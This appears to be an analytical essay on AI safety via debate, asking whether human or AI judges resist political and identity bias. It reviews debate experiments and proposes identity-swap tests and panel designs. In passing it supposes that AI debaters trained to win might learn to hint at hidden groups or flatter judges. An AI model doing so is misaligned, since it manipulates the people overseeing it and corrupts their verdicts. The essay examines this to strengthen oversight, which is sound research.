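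*Analysis of the Political Viewpoint of Policy Statements From Professional Medical Organizations* (2025) used the language model GPT-4 to classify 1,592 statements from six American medical organisations. About a third of the statements were not politically neutral, and 97.5% of those leaned liberal. This makes it harder to use official advice as a neutral standard for judging individual physicians, though it does not show that the organisations were biased, since a statement can lean liberal because the evidence supports it. A Republican physician who rejects an organisation's advice on guns might be protecting a political identity, but so might a Democratic physician who accepts it without checking the evidence.

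## What this implies for experts who judge AI debates

AI developers may ask experts to judge debates between AI systems, a task that none of the earlier experiments tested. The systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a debate judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot answer well unaided. In the paper's example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of either point but can follow both. Training rewards each system for winning, so the method encourages honesty only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

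Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the debate judge accepts, the rebuttal may depend on premises that the judge rejects. They also acknowledged that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs in a hidden picture but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) called for experiments on human debate judges, with people playing the debaters until AI systems were good enough. It suggested that debate might amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Debate could make judges less biased if they are willing to correct a bias once a debater points it out, but more biased if they welcome statements that reinforce it.

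### Lay debate judges with opposing beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on Americans who disagreed about COVID-19. They chose 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates, and asked them to judge whether specific claims about it were true. In some sessions, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and participants could question them. In others, a single copy served as an adviser and argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time. The table shows how often participants were right before and after the sessions.

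| | Two AI debaters | Single AI adviser | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (not statistically significant) |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. Debate's lead over the single adviser, shown in the last column, is far larger for the mainstream group because the single adviser misled that group more. When a mistaken adviser argued against a correct answer, mainstream participants kept that answer 39.5% of the time and sceptics kept it 60.9% of the time.

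These results are encouraging but are weak evidence about identity-protective cognition. The two groups were almost equally accurate before the debates, so many of the claims may not have threatened either group's identity. For example, Rahman and colleagues mention the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks, which supporters and opponents of masks could both accept. The researchers also didn't vary which group each claim favoured.

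For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 laypeople and chose less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not improve after a session with a single adviser. The gain from debate may be smaller than it looks, because a group that starts below 50% on a two-way choice would move towards 50% just by guessing again. A topic like supersonic airliners is also unlikely to trigger identity-protective cognition, because few people's standing with their friends depends on it.

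The way debaters present their arguments can also sway laypeople. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that devices such as jargon and extra length shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

All three experiments concerned questions of fact. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, but nobody can calculate how often a debate judge is right on those. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which experts judge AI debates about values. Any conclusion about how they would perform is therefore an inference from research on court judges, physicians and other experts doing different work.

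### Why protection may not extend to values

Kahan and colleagues do not expect professionals to agree about values. In the 1999 experiment on the death penalty, court judges and law students also ruled on whether capital punishment was constitutional. Kahan and colleagues report that both groups tended to rule in line with their politics, whatever research they had read. They don't count this as bias, because the question calls for a moral judgment, and they are not surprised that moral judgments vary with political outlook. On this view, domain-specific immunity might stop a court judge from favouring a litigant from the judge's own group, but it would not make conservative and liberal judges agree on how to weigh retribution against the risk of executing an innocent person.

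Value questions therefore lack the clearest sign of neutrality in the 2016 experiment, which was that court judges with opposing worldviews agreed. When debate judges do agree about a value question, it may be only because they belong to the same group.

Value questions also can't provide the feedback that trains an expert's intuition. A developer could train people on factual debates with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to debates about values. Irving and Askell treat this as an open question. The 2016 experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would. If bias caused the court judges' divided opinions about climate change, their neutrality about statutes did not carry over even to a question of fact.

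Colleagues' opinions are a poor substitute for feedback. If a company scores debate judges by how often they agree with the rest of their panel, judges who share the majority's values will look skilled, and anyone who notices a bias the others share will look incompetent.

Value questions also don't clearly belong to any one profession. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a hospital should give its last intensive care bed to a 30-year-old who will probably die anyway or to a 70-year-old who will probably recover. A physician can estimate each patient's chances, a lawyer knows what discrimination law allows, and an economist can calculate the expected years of life. None of them learned in training how to weigh those years against each patient's equal claim to treatment, so all three would be working partly outside their field. Even within their field, physicians registered with different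 parties gave different advice about guns, marijuana and abortion.

### The best case for experts

Moral philosophers have the strongest claim to expertise on value questions. They practise applying one principle to many cases, and they often change a single detail of a case to see whether it should matter, much as an identity-swap experiment does. This practice does not seem to protect them from every irrelevant influence. In experiments published in 2015, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' answers about as much as other academics'. Philosophers who reported expertise on those dilemmas were no less affected. But order and wording have nothing to do with group loyalty, so philosophers might still be better than most people at noticing when they have applied a principle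 only to their opponents.

Court judges have different advantages, since they hear both sides, often have to rule for people they dislike, and give reasons that others can criticise. Kahan and colleagues argue that a court judge's expertise is the ability to stay neutral between "competing cultural understandings of the best way to live". A debate judge would need the same ability. But court judges' beliefs about gender predicted their custody decisions, and judges in the war crimes appeal didn't mention in their written reasons what had influenced them. So requiring debate judges to explain their verdicts probably wouldn't expose group loyalty.

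Perhaps developers should not choose debate judges by profession. Irving and Askell note that knowing a subject may be quite different from being good at judging debates about it. They draw a comparison with "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and improved with practice, and they hope researchers can find or train similar "superjudges". This is more promising than relying on credentials. But researchers could identify superforecasters by checking their predictions against events, and they would need another way to score judgments on value questions.

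### Scoring debate judges without a right answer

Irving and Askell describe an experiment that suggests how to do this. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés and randomly gave the applicants names that sounded white or African American. The names significantly changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter. Irving and Askell suggest testing whether a short debate would reduce this kind of discrimination.

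The same approach works for value questions, where the error is to allow a protest by one's own side but forbid the same protest by the other.

In an invented example, two AI systems debate whether a city should let 2,000 marchers block its main bridge for two hours. One system defends the right to protest, and the other defends the people who need to cross. Forty debate judges read the transcript, 20 who lean left and 20 who lean right. Half of each group reads that the marchers want stricter climate laws, and the other half reads that they want weaker ones. The transcripts are otherwise identical. The table shows how many debate judges decided that the march should go ahead.

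| | March for stricter laws | March for weaker laws | Identity effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| Right-leaning | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| Whole panel | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 | |

Across both versions, 60% of the left-leaning debate judges and 50% of the right-leaning ones allowed the march. An honest disagreement about how much protest matters could explain that 10-point gap, but not the 40-point identity effect. Yet the panel as a whole allowed the march by 11 votes to 9 whichever side was marching.

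Forty verdicts are too few for a precise measurement. The 95% interval around the 40 points is about ±28, and a test this small would usually miss an effect of 22 points, the public's average in the 2016 experiment. If each debate judge instead ruled on 25 questions, each in a randomly chosen version, and the verdicts were roughly independent, the interval for the panel would shrink to about ±6 points. The interval for any one judge's identity effect would still be almost ±40 points. Finding superjudges this way would take far more verdicts, nearly 400 from each person to measure the effect to within 10 points.

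The swap test also requires that the group be irrelevant, which people may dispute on a value question. Court judges must by law ignore a litigant's politics, but no rule requires debate judges to ignore what a march is for, and someone could sincerely believe that drivers should be more patient with a march for a better cause. Researchers could deal with this by asking the debate judges beforehand, without naming a cause, whether the cause should count. A judge who says no and then favours their own side has violated their own standard.

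Poor debate judges can also pass the test. For example, a judge could always side with the first speaker, or think nobody should ever be allowed to protest. Factual debates with known answers would help to screen out the judge who favors the first speaker, but not the one who opposes all protest.

### Mixed panels and discussion

In the bridge example, opposite loyalties cancelled out because the panel was evenly split. If 30 members leaned left and 10 leaned right, and they voted at the same rates as before, about 68% would allow the march for stricter climate laws and about 48% would allow the march for weaker ones. The majority verdict would then depend on who was marching. A panel from a single profession could easily be this lopsided or worse. In the Californian count, sociology had 44 registered Democrats for every Republican.

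Balancing a panel politically also does not correct a bias that all its members share, such as loyalty to their profession. Irving and Askell note that majority voting can turn slightly good judgment into very good judgment, but can make slightly bad judgment worse.

Group voting seems to help a little on factual questions. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 61.3% of individuals chose the right answer after a debate. Simple majority votes among these people were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. Weighting makes sense for factual questions because the more confident participants were more often right. On a value question, the most confident people may be the most committed to their group, so equal votes seem safer.

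Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Discussion had helped development officials with the minimum-wage figures, but that problem had an answer they could check. On a value question, panel members may give in to the majority. Carro and colleagues saw this in panels of three copies of one AI model. Members in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, and members in the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Human panels may behave differently, but collecting votes before any discussion would be an easy precaution.

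### Hiding the group and separating the facts

Debate judges can't easily favour their own group if they don't know which group stands to gain. Hiding the labels worked with the Danish councillors who compared "School A" and "School B". In the bridge debate, an editor could replace both causes with "a change in the law".

This remedy suits only some debates, because on topics like abortion or gun ownership the judge can tell from the arguments which side would benefit. AI debaters trained to win might also learn to hint at the hidden group or flatter the judge's own group, so someone would have to check the transcripts for this.

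Developers could also separate the facts from the values. Traffic engineers could estimate how long the march would delay ambulances, and the main panel would have to accept their estimate, so it could no longer protect its side by disputing the length of the delay. People with relevant training would handle the factual part, and they could sometimes find out later whether they had been right. But experts can be biased about facts in their own field, like the officials who misread figures about the minimum wage. The separation is also rarely complete. Irving and Askell describe values as entangled with many facts about the world, and even estimating a delay requires choosing whether to count average delays or the worst ones.

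The panel may still disagree about values after the facts are settled. Irving and Askell think that an AI system facing such a disagreement could choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or leave the question for people to discuss further. They consider inaction a fallback that is usually safe. But inaction can favor one side. If the city is still discussing the march when its date passes, the opponents get the outcome they wanted.

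### AI models as debate judges

When Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal, it followed precedent rather than sympathy, unlike the federal judges. That makes AI debate judges look attractive, but a debate about values may offer no precedent to follow, and ignoring sympathy is not always a virtue. A newspaper commentary reproduced in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the result might show either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) conclude that AI should support human judgment in courts rather than try to replicate it entirely.

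Evidence that people are less consistent than AI models can be misleading. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model tested came closer to court judges' average sentence than the court judges did, and treats this as a sign that models can be more accurate. Suppose three court judges sentence the same offender to 10, 20 and 30 months. A model that chooses 22 months is closer to the 20-month average than two of them, whatever the right sentence is. If the court judges share a bias, such as leniency towards women, their average reflects it.

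Panels of AI models may have the same problem. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models that check whether answers are correct, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single model 89.55%. The top models made most of the same mistakes, so adding more of them barely improved accuracy.

Debate has had mixed effects on AI judges. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched their human participants, it reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the people. Carro and colleagues instructed several models to start from either true or false beliefs. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91% to 93% when its starting belief was true, but lowered it from 13% to 8% when the belief was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in both cases. Stronger models have since appeared, so these results are a better guide to what developers should test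 than to what current models would do.

The swap test would be much easier to run on AI models. A person who reads both versions of the bridge debate will notice what has changed, but a model can judge each version with no memory of the other. A developer could run thousands of these pairs and find out fairly precisely whether a model favours one political side.
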